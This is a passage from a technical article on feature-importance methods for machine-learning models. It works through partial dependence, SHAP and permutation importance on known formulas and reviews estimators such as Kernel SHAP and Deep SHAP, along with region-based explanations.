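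Partial dependence uses only the network's predictions, and on this problem accurate predictions are enough to separate the real inputs from the idle ones. The gap between the network and the formula has a variance of about 0.5. Because the inputs are independent, that variance is the sum of the variances of the gap's main effects and interactions. The gap can therefore shift the partial dependence scores of any two inputs by amounts whose squares add up to at most 0.5, so the two shifts total at most 1. An idle input could outrank a real one only if the shifts totaled more than 1.44, the score of the weakest real input. The same bound applies to root mean square SHAP scores. Any network whose true R² on this problem is above about 0.92 must therefore rank the five real inputs above the five idle ones by either score, whatever its weights. The bound is too loose to determine the order of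 the five real inputs.

### The ranking that the formula implies

Greenwell and colleagues did not compute SHAP values for their network, but a little calculus gives both SHAP and partial dependence scores for the inputs of the formula itself.

The curve of x₄ is a straight line of slope 10, so its standard deviation is 10/√12, or 2.89. The standard deviation for x₅ is half that. The U-shaped curve of x₃ has a standard deviation of 20/√180, or 1.49. The curve of x₁ is the average of 10 sin(πx₁x₂) over all values of x₂, plus a constant. That average is 10(1 − cos πx₁)/(πx₁), which rises from 0 to about 7.2 near x₁ = 0.74 and then falls to 6.4 at x₁ = 1. Its standard deviation is 2.17, and the curve of x₂ has the same standard deviation by symmetry.

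SHAP adds half of the interaction between x₁ and x₂ to the main effect of each. The interaction has a variance of 1.79, about 7% of the formula's total. Half of it has a quarter of that variance, so the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 4.70 + 0.45 = 5.15 and a root mean square of 2.27. The other inputs don't interact, so their SHAP values lie on their centred curves.

| Input | Partial dependence score | Root mean square SHAP | Mean absolute SHAP |
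|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| x₁ and x₂, each | 2.17 | 2.27 | 1.90 |
| x₃ | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| x₅ | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| x₆ to x₁₀, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores rank the inputs in the same order. The interaction raises the scores of x₁ and x₂ in the root mean square column by about 5%, not nearly enough to reach the score of x₄, but a stronger interaction could make the two methods rank the inputs differently.

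The ranking is least secure between x₃ and x₅, whose scores differ by only 3%. If an analyst scored the exact formula over 500 random rows, chance differences in the rows would put x₅ ahead of x₃ about one time in seven. Small errors in the fitted model can do the same. Greenwell and Boehmke fitted projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of the inputs, to 500 rows from the formula. Their partial dependence scores wrongly put x₅ ahead of x₃, at 1.53 to 1.38. An updated version of their article, with newer software, gives the same wrong order, at 1.53 to 1.46.

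A cruder model can produce much larger errors. The decision tree in R-universe's introduction to vip largely missed the U-shaped effect of x₃, so x₃ scores only 0.40 by partial dependence and 0.30 by mean absolute SHAP, when the formula gives 1.49 and 1.28. Both scores reflect what the tree learned, but they understate the importance of x₃ in the formula. For this reason, Greenwell and colleagues stress that an analyst has to tune and train the model properly before ranking its inputs.

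### Computing SHAP values for the network

The formula's SHAP values come from calculus, but computing the network's takes many runs. The most direct method, *exact enumeration*, computes the worth of all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions of inputs for each row to explain. This takes one run of the network for every pairing of a coalition with a background row. The Shapley formula then turns the 1,024 worths into ten SHAP values.

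With 500 background rows, one SHAP explanation takes 512,000 runs of the network, and explaining all 500 rows takes 256 million. Ten partial dependence curves with 25 grid points each need 10 × 25 × 500 = 125,000 runs in total, about two thousand times fewer than the 256 million. Partial dependence needs fewer runs because it uses only the ten coalitions that contain a single input, and it evaluates each at 25 grid points instead of 500 rows.

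A coarse grid introduces a small error. If the 25 points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the sample standard deviation is 6% too high for x₄ and x₅ and 10% too high for x₃.

A laptop can finish the 256 million runs in minutes because each run of such a small network takes fewer than a hundred multiplications. But every extra input doubles the work, so twenty inputs would need 262 billion runs. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the enumeration routine of the widely used shap library on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. With 100 background rows, the routine took seconds for networks with up to about a million coalitions and ran out of memory beyond that. Computing exact SHAP values for general neural networks is #P-hard, which puts it in a class of counting problems for which nobody expects a fast general method.

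#### Sampling orders

*Permutation sampling* draws a few random orderings of the inputs, computes each input's marginal contribution in every one, and averages over those orderings instead of all possible ones.

The credit an input gets from a single order can differ considerably from its SHAP value. In a row with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, the sine term is 9.51, against an average of 5.25. It averages 6.37 when only x₁ is known and 7.20 when only x₂ is known. If x₁ comes before x₂, x₁ gets 6.37 − 5.25 = 1.12. If it comes after, it gets 9.51 − 7.20 = 2.31. Its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 1.72. For x₂, the credit is 1.95 before x₁ and 3.14 after, and the SHAP value is 2.55. The positions of the other inputs make no difference, because their effects are added to the sine term.

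In any one order, the later input of an interacting pair receives the whole interaction. Reversing the order gives it to the other input, and averaging the two results gives the equal split that SHAP requires. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that one order and its reverse therefore give exact values whenever a model has no interactions among three or more inputs. The shap manual had stated this, but they could not find a published proof. Friedman's formula has no such interactions. An order of ten inputs and its reverse involve only 20 different coalitions, so all 500 rows need 5 million runs instead of 256 million.

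Each hidden unit in the fitted network applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of all ten inputs. This creates interactions among groups of inputs of every size, though most are probably tiny in a network this close to the formula. One pair of input orderings therefore only approximates the SHAP values, and averaging over more pairs improves the approximation.

#### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator from Lundberg and Lee, gets all the SHAP values from one regression. Each coalition becomes a row of a new data set with ten columns, one per input, holding 1 if the coalition includes the input and 0 if not. The outcome is the coalition's worth. The regression must reproduce the average prediction for the empty coalition and the actual prediction for the full one. Its coefficients are then the SHAP values, provided that a coalition of s inputs out of M has the weight

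(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

With ten inputs, each coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, seventy times the 0.0014 of each coalition of five. There are far more coalitions of five, which partly offsets the difference. Coalitions of one and nine together hold 39% of the total weight.

The sine term shows why a regression can reproduce an average over orders. There are only two coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Fitted alone, these two would give coefficients of 1.12 for x₁ and 1.95 for x₂, which add up to 3.07. But the coefficients must add up to 9.51 − 5.25 = 4.26. Because the two coalitions have equal weights, the least-squares solution divides the missing 1.19 equally, which gives 1.72 and 2.55, the same values as the average over orders.

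A regression on all the coalitions would take as much computation as enumeration, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of them, usually drawn with probabilities proportional to the weights. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its inputs and one that used three of its hundred. With the same number of model runs, Kernel SHAP came closer to the true values than sampling for each input separately, particularly when they added a penalty that shrinks small coefficients to zero.

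As with orders, it helps to sample coalitions in pairs, each with its complement, which contains the inputs that the coalition leaves out. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this version is also exact when no interaction involves more than two inputs. In that case, nine suitable coalitions and their complements are enough for ten inputs. Adding the empty and full coalitions again gives a total of 20.

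#### Deep SHAP

The methods so far treat the network as a sealed box. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, uses its layers. For a network with one hidden layer it compares the explained row with one background row at a time:

1. For each hidden unit, find how far the weighted sum differs between the two rows, and how far the unit's output differs. Divide the second difference by the first to get the unit's average slope.
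2. For each input, multiply its own difference by its weight into the unit, the unit's slope and the unit's output weight.
3. Add these products over the eight units.
4. Average the results over the background rows.

The products add up to the difference between the two predictions, so local accuracy holds. The slope is an approximation because it treats each unit as a straight line between the two rows, which divides the unit's change among the inputs in proportion to their weighted differences. The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which inputs are added, so the two results can differ. For example, a unit that returns *a* + *b* − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise rises from 0 to 2 between a background row of zeros and a row with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. Deep SHAP assigns 0.67 of this rise to *a*, because *a* accounts for one third of the increase in *a* + *b*. The Shapley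 value of *a* is 0.5, the average of the 0 it adds when it comes first and the 1 it adds when it comes second.

Deep SHAP takes little compute. Explaining 500 rows against 500 background rows takes 250,000 comparisons, each needing about as much compute as one run of the network. The total is close to what partial dependence needs.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured how well such shortcuts work on networks trained on known formulas. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks on 2,000 rows with twelve inputs of weak, medium or strong effect, and correlated each method's attributions with the true effects. The correlations were strong for Deep SHAP and a related gradient-based method, similar to those for a general-purpose SHAP estimator. In another experiment, only ten of twenty inputs mattered, and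 Koenen and Wright counted how many of the ten largest attributions in each row belonged to those ten. A version of Deep SHAP with a more refined rule for the hidden units was the most reliable overall, ahead of the general-purpose estimator.

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that those formulas had no interactions or correlated inputs. A network trained well on an additive formula has little interaction for Deep SHAP to divide wrongly, so the results probably overstate the method's accuracy.

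### How large the estimation errors are

Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this for Kernel SHAP and gave a formula for the size of the error, which was already accurate at 256 samples in a four-input example. In a ten-input example, paired orders had clearly smaller errors than paired coalitions for the same number of draws. But each paired order needs 20 coalition values, compared with two for each pair of coalitions, and paired coalitions had smaller errors when both methods used the same number of coalition values.

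If an input is additive in the model, a single order of the inputs gives its exact SHAP value, however complicated the rest of the model is. Kernel SHAP does not guarantee this. In a five-input example where x₁ interacted only with x₂, one paired order gave x₁ its exact value of −0.815, while Kernel SHAP with 100 samples gave −0.859. This can affect rankings, because Kernel SHAP can give a small nonzero value to an input that the model ignores.

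These errors don't average out in a global score, because taking absolute values or squares removes their signs. Suppose the estimated SHAP values have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, unrelated to the true values. In Friedman's problem, the root mean square score of x₅ would rise from 1.44 to 1.53, and that of an idle input from 0 to 0.5. Errors of the same size for every input don't change the ranking, but errors of different sizes can swap inputs with similar scores. For example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.37 in the SHAP values of x₅, but not x₃, would be enough to make their scores equal.

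#### Choosing coalitions better

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tries to get more accuracy out of the same number of model runs, for example by changing which coalitions are sampled. A regression row's *leverage* measures how much the row can influence the fit, and Musco and Witter showed that a coalition's leverage is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size. Sampling in proportion to leverage therefore chooses every size equally often. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains this and adapts the idea to another estimator. With ten inputs, coalitions of one or nine inputs make up 22% of the sample, down from 39%.

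Theory does not clearly settle how much this helps. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many coalitions are enough for the error to take its predictable form. With n inputs, this number grows like n log⁴ n for Kernel SHAP and n log² n for leverage sampling. *Adalina* (2026) analyses a simpler variant of Kernel SHAP and finds that the number of model evaluations needed grows at the same rate for both ways of sampling, with a larger constant in the bound for leverage sampling. Both results are upper bounds, so neither shows which method does better on a given network.

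*PolySHAP* (2026) makes Kernel SHAP's straight-line regression more flexible by adding interaction terms. With enough samples, terms for pairs of inputs reduced the error, and terms for triples reduced it further. But when the coalitions came in complementary pairs, ordinary Kernel SHAP gave exactly the same values as the version with pairwise terms. Pairing the coalitions therefore gives the benefit of those terms without extra computation, which also explains why it is exact for Friedman's formula.

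*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes TreeMSR, which fits a tree model to the sampled coalitions and then uses sampling to correct the fit. Its mean squared error averaged 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ over eight data sets, compared with 8.76 × 10⁻⁴ for Kernel SHAP. The error was about 400 times smaller on the NHANES health survey but only 15% smaller on a real-estate data set.

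#### Checking estimators against exact values

Researchers have mostly tested SHAP estimators on tree models, for which exact values are quick to compute, or on very small networks. Boetius and colleagues extended the exact calculation to larger networks by borrowing from *neural network verification*, which proves that a network's output stays within certain bounds for a whole range of inputs. Their algorithm starts with all the coalitions in one group and computes a lower and an upper bound that hold for the worth of every coalition in it at once. It then splits the group by whether the coalitions include a particular input, computes tighter bounds for each half, and repeats the process. At every stage it can turn these into guaranteed bounds on each SHAP value. Wherever the network behaves like a linear function across a whole group, the lower and upper bounds for that group meet immediately.

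For a network trained on a data set about mushrooms, the algorithm found exact values in a median of 25 seconds, where enumeration had run out of memory. The largest networks it solved exactly had 2²⁵ coalitions, about 33 million, and took 316 seconds. For one network with sixty inputs, it took 13 seconds to find bounds within 10% of the network's output either way, but it did not reach the exact values. On three other data sets, each with fewer than sixty inputs, it could not produce tight bounds.

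Boetius and colleagues used exact values to check the estimators on networks. Leverage sampling beat ordinary Kernel SHAP, as it had in earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR did well on some data sets and poorly on others, which its results on tree models had not suggested. A single sampling estimate is fast but comes without a measure of its error. Repeating Kernel SHAP 100 times to measure that error, at the largest sample the memory allowed, took 346 seconds on the mushroom network, about fourteen times as long as the exact calculation.

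When many rows need explaining, replacing the model with a surrogate can be faster than sampling it. Gevaert and Saeys built such a surrogate from main effects and pairwise interactions. On a California housing data set with ten inputs, they explained 1,000 rows against 100 background rows, and Kernel SHAP took about 145 times as long as training and running the surrogate. Greenwell and Boehmke warn that SHAP scores may be impractical for training sets of more than about 3,000 rows, and suggest using a reasonable sample of the rows. For a network like the one fitted to Friedman's formula, a paired method on a few hundred rows should be accurate enough to rank every input except x₃ and x₅, whose order depends as much on the fitted network and the rows as on the estimator.

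## A model in which one input switches between two others

The interaction in Friedman's formula accounts for about 7% of the variance of its output, too little to change the ranking. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) opens with a model in which interactions account for half of the variance. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The model has five independent inputs, x₀ to x₄, each uniform between −1 and 1. Its output is x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ when x₁ is negative. It ignores x₃ and x₄.

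To derive the decomposition, let s be 1 when x₁ is at least 0 and −1 when x₁ is negative. Then

f = ½x₀ + ½x₂ + ½s·x₀ − ½s·x₂.

The average prediction is 0, and every term averages to zero over any input it contains. When the inputs are independent, terms with this property are the main effects and interactions. So x₀ and x₂ have main effects, and x₁ interacts with each of them but has no main effect.

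When x₁ is set to a positive value in every row, the average prediction is the average of x₀, and when it is set to a negative value, the average prediction is the average of x₂. Both averages are 0, so the partial dependence curve of x₁ is flat. Its partial dependence score is zero, the same as for the unused inputs x₃ and x₄, while x₀ and x₂ score 0.29 each.

SHAP adds half of each interaction to the main effects:

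- x₀ gets ¾x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and ¼x₀ otherwise;
- x₂ gets ¼x₂ when x₁ is at least 0, and ¾x₂ otherwise;
- x₁ gets ¼s(x₀ − x₂).

In a row with x₀ = 0.8, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.6, the prediction is 0.8, and the SHAP values are 0.6, 0.35 and −0.15. The SHAP value of x₀ is x₀ times a multiplier. Over all rows, the absolute value of x₀ averages 1/2 and the multiplier averages 1/2, so the global SHAP score of x₀ is 1/4. The score of x₂ is the same. The SHAP value of x₁ is a quarter of the difference between x₀ and x₂. Two independent inputs on this range differ by 2/3 on average, so x₁ has a score of 1/6.

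Laberge and colleagues also include *permutation importance*, which measures how much worse a model's predictions get when an analyst shuffles one input's values among the rows. In their version, the analyst replaces each prediction with its average over random values of the input and takes the mean squared change. Averaging over x₁ changes the prediction to ½(x₀ + x₂), and the mean squared change is 1/6. Averaging over x₀ changes the prediction in only half of the rows, from x₀ to 0, which also gives 1/6. The same calculation gives 1/6 for x₂.

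| Input | Partial dependence score | Global SHAP score | Permutation importance (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| x₂ | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| x₃ and x₄, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tie at zero matters if someone uses the ranking to choose which inputs to keep. Dropping the three inputs with flat curves would remove x₁, and the best model using the remaining inputs, ½(x₀ + x₂), explains only half of the variance.

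The partial dependence curve of x₁ is flat only because the two inputs it selects between, x₀ and x₂, have the same average. If x₂ ran from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, with everything else the same, the average prediction would be 1 when x₁ is negative and 0 otherwise. The partial dependence score of x₁ would rise from 0 to 0.5 and its SHAP score from 1/6 to 1/2, ranking it first by both measures.

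### One curve for each row

An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one row changes as one input varies and the row's other inputs stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE curves because the average can hide relationships that differ between rows.

In the switching model, each ICE curve of x₁ is a step at 0, from the row's value of x₂ to its value of x₀. Half of the steps go up and half go down, by as much as 2, and their average is a flat line. The ICE curves of x₀ have a slope of 1 in half of the rows and are flat in the other half. Their average has a slope of ½, although no single row's curve does.

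Averaging the standard deviations of each input's ICE curves gives 0.33 for x₁ and 0.29 each for x₀ and x₂, so x₁ now comes first. Averaging the variances instead gives 1/6 for all three, the same as permutation importance.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in a fitted model in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on 1,000 rows of simulated data. The target was 3X₁ + 6X₂ when X₃ was at least 0 and 3X₁ − 6X₂ when X₃ was negative, with noise added in both cases. The partial dependence curve of X₂ was almost flat, while some of its ICE curves rose and others fell.

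Centred ICE curves remove differences in starting level, and derivative ICE curves show where along the input's range the interaction is strongest. Neither plot shows which other input is involved. To find it, an analyst can plot the average prediction against two inputs at once, or group the curves by the value of a suspected second input.

### A full reversal

For the formula in the forest example, partial dependence gives X₁ a score of 1.73 and the others zero, but the global SHAP scores are 1.5 for all three inputs. With a slightly stronger interaction, X₂ and X₃ would rank ahead of X₁ by SHAP but still last by partial dependence.

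A smaller model shows the complete reversal. Let

f = x₃ + 4x₁x₂,

where the three inputs are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average prediction is 0. Fixing x₁ at either value leaves x₂ to average the product out to zero, so x₁ has a flat curve, and so does x₂. The curve of x₃ takes the values −1 and 1. The partial dependence scores are therefore 1 for x₃ and 0 for x₁ and x₂.

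SHAP divides the product equally between x₁ and x₂, so each gets 2x₁x₂, which is always 2 or −2. The SHAP value of x₃ is x₃ itself. The global SHAP scores are 2, 2 and 1, so x₃ comes last, although partial dependence ranks it first. Dropping x₁ and x₂ because their partial dependence curves are flat would again be a mistake, since their product accounts for 16/17 of the variance.

If the coefficient 4 is replaced by c, the SHAP score of x₁ is half the size of c, and the SHAP order reverses when c exceeds 2. The permutation importance of x₁, measured as a root mean square, is c, so that order reverses when c exceeds 1. At c = 1.5, permutation importance ranks x₁ and x₂ first, SHAP ranks x₃ first by a narrow margin, and partial dependence ranks x₃ first and gives the other inputs a score of zero.

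Global SHAP scores can't distinguish the switching model from the additive model x₃ + 2x₁ + 2x₂, because both models score 2, 2 and 1 for x₁, x₂ and x₃. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that individual SHAP values can't show whether a model contains main effects or complex interactions. Partial dependence does distinguish the two models, since x₁ and x₂ score 2 in the additive model and 0 in the switching model. For this reason, Laberge and colleagues recommend showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation scores side by side when explaining a model over a whole data set.

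### What a disagreement implies

Laberge and colleagues write permutation importance, SHAP and partial dependence in terms of the same components. All three include an input's main effect. Permutation importance also adds each of the input's interactions in full, SHAP adds an equal share of each, and partial dependence adds none. So if these local explanations disagree, the model must have interactions.

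This holds even when the inputs are correlated, as long as all three methods use the same background data, but it does not cover conditional SHAP. It also concerns explanations of single rows, not rankings. Rankings can disagree without any interaction if they summarise the same values with different statistics, as in the additive model A + 3B when B is rare. They can also agree despite an interaction, as in 2a + b + 4ab.

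The disagreement between partial dependence and SHAP can be measured by squaring the gap between each input's partial dependence and SHAP value, summing over the inputs, and averaging over the rows. With independent inputs, this equals the sum of the interactions' variances, each divided by the number of inputs involved. In the switching model, each of the two interactions involves two inputs and has a variance of 1/12, so the disagreement is 1/12. The disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance is the sum of the same variances, each multiplied by the number of inputs involved, which is 1/3.

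### Splitting the data into regions

The switching model is complicated overall but simple on either side of x₁ = 0. Laberge and colleagues exploit this by explaining a model separately in regions where it is nearly additive. They find the regions with a decision tree, which they call an FD-Tree, for functional decomposition:

1. Take a sample of rows, 600 in their experiments. For every pair of rows and every input, run the model on one row with that input's value copied from the other, and store the result.
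2. Use the stored results to estimate how much interaction the model has within a group of rows.
3. Try splitting the rows at different thresholds of the inputs that interact most, and keep the split that leaves the least interaction in the two halves.
4. Repeat within each half, down to a chosen depth.
5. Explain the model in each final region, with only that region's rows as background data.

In the switching model, the variance of the interactions is 1/6 before any split. Splitting x₀ at 0 would remove three eighths of it, and splitting x₁ at 0 would remove all of it. On the simulated data, the search chose to split x₁ at 0.02. The model is then practically equal to x₀ in the upper region and to x₂ in the lower region, and all three methods agree. But x₁ now scores zero in both regions because its whole effect is in the rule that separates them, so a regional ranking makes sense only together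 with its tree.

#### A neural network

Laberge and colleagues also trained a neural network on a formula with two switches. The target is sin(πx₂) when x₀ and x₁ are both at least 0, and −2x₂² + x₃ otherwise. SHAP values and partial dependence curves disagreed widely, and the effect of x₀ was especially hard to interpret.

The formula shows why. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the partial dependence curve of x₀ rises by only 1/3 at 0. In the half of the rows where x₁ is negative, x₀ has no effect. In the other half, moving x₀ past 0 changes the output by between about −1.6 and 3, depending on x₂ and x₃. A tree of depth two recovered the structure from the network by splitting x₁ at 0, then splitting the part where x₁ is positive at x₀ = 0. SHAP and partial dependence agreed much better within the three resulting regions. Two of these regions have the same formula and are separate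 only because the tree splits on one input at a time.

#### Six real data sets

The larger test used tree-based models on six data sets: incomes from the US census, credit card defaults in Taiwan, a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, bicycle rentals in Washington, a simulated robot arm and California house prices. For each data set, Laberge and colleagues trained five random forests and five gradient-boosted models, 60 in all. They then grew nine FD-Trees on each model, one for every combination of three depths and three measures of interaction, for a total of 540.

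Even random splits reduce the disagreement between explanations, because predictions vary less within a small region, which shrinks the explanations and the gaps between them. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output, which make the predictions within each region as similar as possible. The ordinary trees shrank the explanations most, but FD-Trees reduced the disagreement significantly more than either alternative. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from removing interactions.

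The three measures of interaction performed similarly, but their differences were statistically significant in seven of twelve comparisons, covering local and global explanations on each data set. In all seven, the best measure was the gap between partial dependence and permutation importance.

In the bicycle data, the input that records whether a day is a working day is a real counterpart to x₁. For one random forest, it ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence. Every FD-Tree on this data set split on it first. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the input mainly switches between two daily patterns.

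In California, a tree with four regions split only on latitude and longitude and put Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose in separate regions. In the census models, the forests' trees first separated married from unmarried people. Among older people, age then lowered the predicted chance of a high income if they were married and raised it if they were not.

The remedy worked less well on the robot arm, where the effect of each joint angle depends on several others. Even with eight regions, disagreements remained about some angles. On the marketing data, the partial dependence curves still matched SHAP values poorly in some regions, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that it may be safer not to explain the model there.

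#### More networks, and some limits

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) generalise the method in *GRANITE* and apply it to a neural network trained on the bicycle data. They learned the regions from training rows and measured the gap between ICE and partial dependence curves on test rows. One level of splits left 26% of the original gap, two levels left 10% and three levels, with at most eight regions, left 3%. The figures for boosted trees were 30%, 12% and 4%, so splitting reduced the gap at least as much for the network.

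Laberge and colleagues also worked with the helicopter manufacturer Bell Textron on networks that predict the load on a pitch link, a part that needs frequent inspection. A single split, on how far forward the pilot holds the cyclic control, showed that altitude affects the load more when the control is well forward. They took this to mean that altitude matters more at high speed, and Bell's experts confirmed this.

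Splitting the data into regions works best when effects change abruptly. For the product of two inputs that are uniform between −1 and 1, splitting one input at 0 leaves a quarter of the interaction's variance within the regions, and a second level of splits leaves a sixteenth. Herbinger and colleagues warn that smooth interactions may need many regions, each with its own ranking.

Splitting the input space into regions also doesn't determine how much credit each interacting input deserves. In the model x₃ + 4x₁x₂, splitting on x₁ gives two additive regions, in which x₂ scores 4, x₃ scores 1 and x₁ scores 0. Splitting on x₂ works equally well but swaps the scores of x₁ and x₂. The two inputs play identical roles in the model, yet the arbitrary choice of split ranks one first and the other last.

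### The dispute over equal sharing

SHAP avoids an arbitrary choice between two interacting inputs by giving each half of their joint effect. Critics reply that this equal split is also a convention, and can be misleading. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, whose inputs are independent with mean zero. In a row where all three equal 1, each input gets a SHAP value of 1, but changing x₂ or x₃ moves the prediction twice as much as the same change in x₁. They propose giving interacting inputs a single joint value, so that x₂ and x₃ get 2 together and x₁ gets 1.

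Setting each input to zero in turn changes the prediction by 1, 2 and 2. These changes add up to 5, but the prediction is only 3, because single changes count the interaction twice. Any method whose shares add up to the prediction therefore has to give at least one input less than its single-change effect, so equal sharing isn't the cause of the conflict in this example.

Giving a group of interacting inputs one joint value avoids the conflict without dividing the interaction among them, but it does not rank the inputs within the group. In the switching model, x₁ interacts with both x₀ and x₂, so all three belong to one group, which receives the whole prediction. In a neural network where most inputs interact at least slightly, the group could contain nearly every input unless the analyst ignores weak interactions. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive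 Feature Grouping*, also group inputs, and prove that the remaining disagreements come from interactions between groups.

Equal sharing is usually justified by the symmetry axiom, because an interaction that needs both inputs gives no reason to favour either one. Someone who rejects symmetry can choose another split, so it is worth checking how much the rankings depend on the choice of split.

In the model x₃ + 4x₁x₂, the partial dependence ranking fails however the 4 is split, because at least one of x₁ and x₂ gets 2 or more and x₃ has only 1. In the switching model, the choice of split matters more. Suppose x₁ receives a fraction q of each interaction and its partner receives the rest. The global score of x₁ is then q/3, and the scores of x₀ and x₂ are 1/4 whatever q is. Equal sharing gives x₁ a score of 1/6 and puts it third, but a share above three quarters would put it first. So x₁ outranks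 the unused inputs under any split that gives it something, but whether it ranks behind x₀ and x₂ depends on the split.

#### Sharing along a path

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) argues that an unequal split can be the correct one. Its example is the function x₁x₂² + x₃, with all three inputs going from 0 to 1. Equal sharing gives x₁ and x₂ half of the interaction each. The alternative moves all the inputs together in small steps and credits each with the change it causes in each step. When x₁ and x₂ have both reached t, x₁ is changing the output at a rate of t² and x₂ at a rate of 2t². Over the whole path, x₁ gets 1/3 of the interaction and x₂ gets 2/3. *Aumann-SHAP* treats these shares as the ground truth and the equal split as a bias.

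That goes too far, because the shares depend on the units of measurement. If z = x₂², the interaction becomes x₁z. If x₂ were a circle's radius, for example, z would be proportional to its area. The predictions are the same and z also goes from 0 to 1, but the path calculation now gives each input half. SHAP values don't change under such a conversion, because they use only the model's outputs at the start and end values of each input. The path method also uses how the output changes between those values, which is useful when the units have a natural meaning.

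#### Credit for an input that has no effect in the row

A different criticism concerns single rows. In the example with x₀ = 0.8, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.6, the output is x₀ and changing x₂ alone doesn't affect it, but SHAP assigns −0.15 to x₂. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel argue that Shapley values can't reliably detect which inputs are locally important, even when the values are calculated exactly and the inputs are independent.

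The −0.15 comes from the half of the orders in which x₂ enters before x₁. While x₁ is unknown, there is an even chance that x₂ will be the output, so learning that x₂ is −0.6 lowers the expected prediction by 0.3. If x₁ enters first, x₂ adds nothing. The −0.15 is correct as a share of the difference from the average prediction, but it is a poor guide to which inputs to change to alter this output. The row's ICE curves are better for that, because the curve of x₂ is flat and the curve of x₁ drops from 0.8 to −0.6 as x₁ falls below 0.

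### Which ranking suits which question

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify methods by how much of an input's interactions they include. Partial dependence gives the *pure* effect of revealing an input when all the others are unknown. Permutation importance gives the *full* effect of hiding an input when all the others are known. SHAP gives a *partial* effect, averaged over every stage from none of the other inputs being known to all of them being known.

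Partial dependence suits an analyst who wants to know how the average prediction responds to one input. Permutation importance is better for finding out which inputs the model relies on when it has all the others. SHAP suits someone who has to account for each prediction completely, with shares that add up. The switching input does not affect the average prediction, but the model relies on it as much as on any other input.

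The choice between pure, partial and full effects can change the sign of an input's effect. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a language model that scores film reviews. It gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because it contributes mostly in combination with "bad" and "enjoyable".

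Pure and full effects also take much less computation than SHAP values, because each needs the worths of only two coalitions. Herbinger and colleagues note that the same model runs can be used for both. With ten inputs and 500 rows, computing the partial dependence and permutation scores of every input takes 2.5 million runs, while exact SHAP values by enumeration take 256 million.

When the inputs are independent, the root mean square SHAP score lies between the partial dependence score and the root mean square permutation score, provided all three use the same rows. If the other two scores nearly coincide for every input, the SHAP scores must be close to them, and an analyst can skip the SHAP calculation, which takes more computation. If they differ as much as they do for x₁, at 0 and 0.41, interactions are large enough to change the ranking.

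## Two inputs that are strongly correlated

Most of the models so far had independent inputs, for which marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values. Correlation makes these values differ even for the model f = x₁, if the data also contain an input x₂ that the model ignores. Suppose both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9.

Changing x₂ never changes a prediction, so its partial dependence curve is flat and its marginal SHAP value is zero in every row. The marginal SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ itself. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is 0.80, so the global SHAP scores are 0.80 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

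Conditional SHAP starts from different worths, because x₂ carries information about x₁:

- With nothing known, the expected prediction is 0.
- With only x₁ known, it is x₁.
- With only x₂ known, it is 0.9x₂, the expected value of x₁ among cases with that x₂.
- With both known, it is x₁.

The input x₂ adds 0.9x₂ if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45x₂. Likewise, x₁ adds x₁ if it enters first and x₁ − 0.9x₂ if it enters second, so its SHAP value is x₁ − 0.45x₂. In a row where both inputs equal 1, x₁ gets 0.55 and x₂ gets 0.45.

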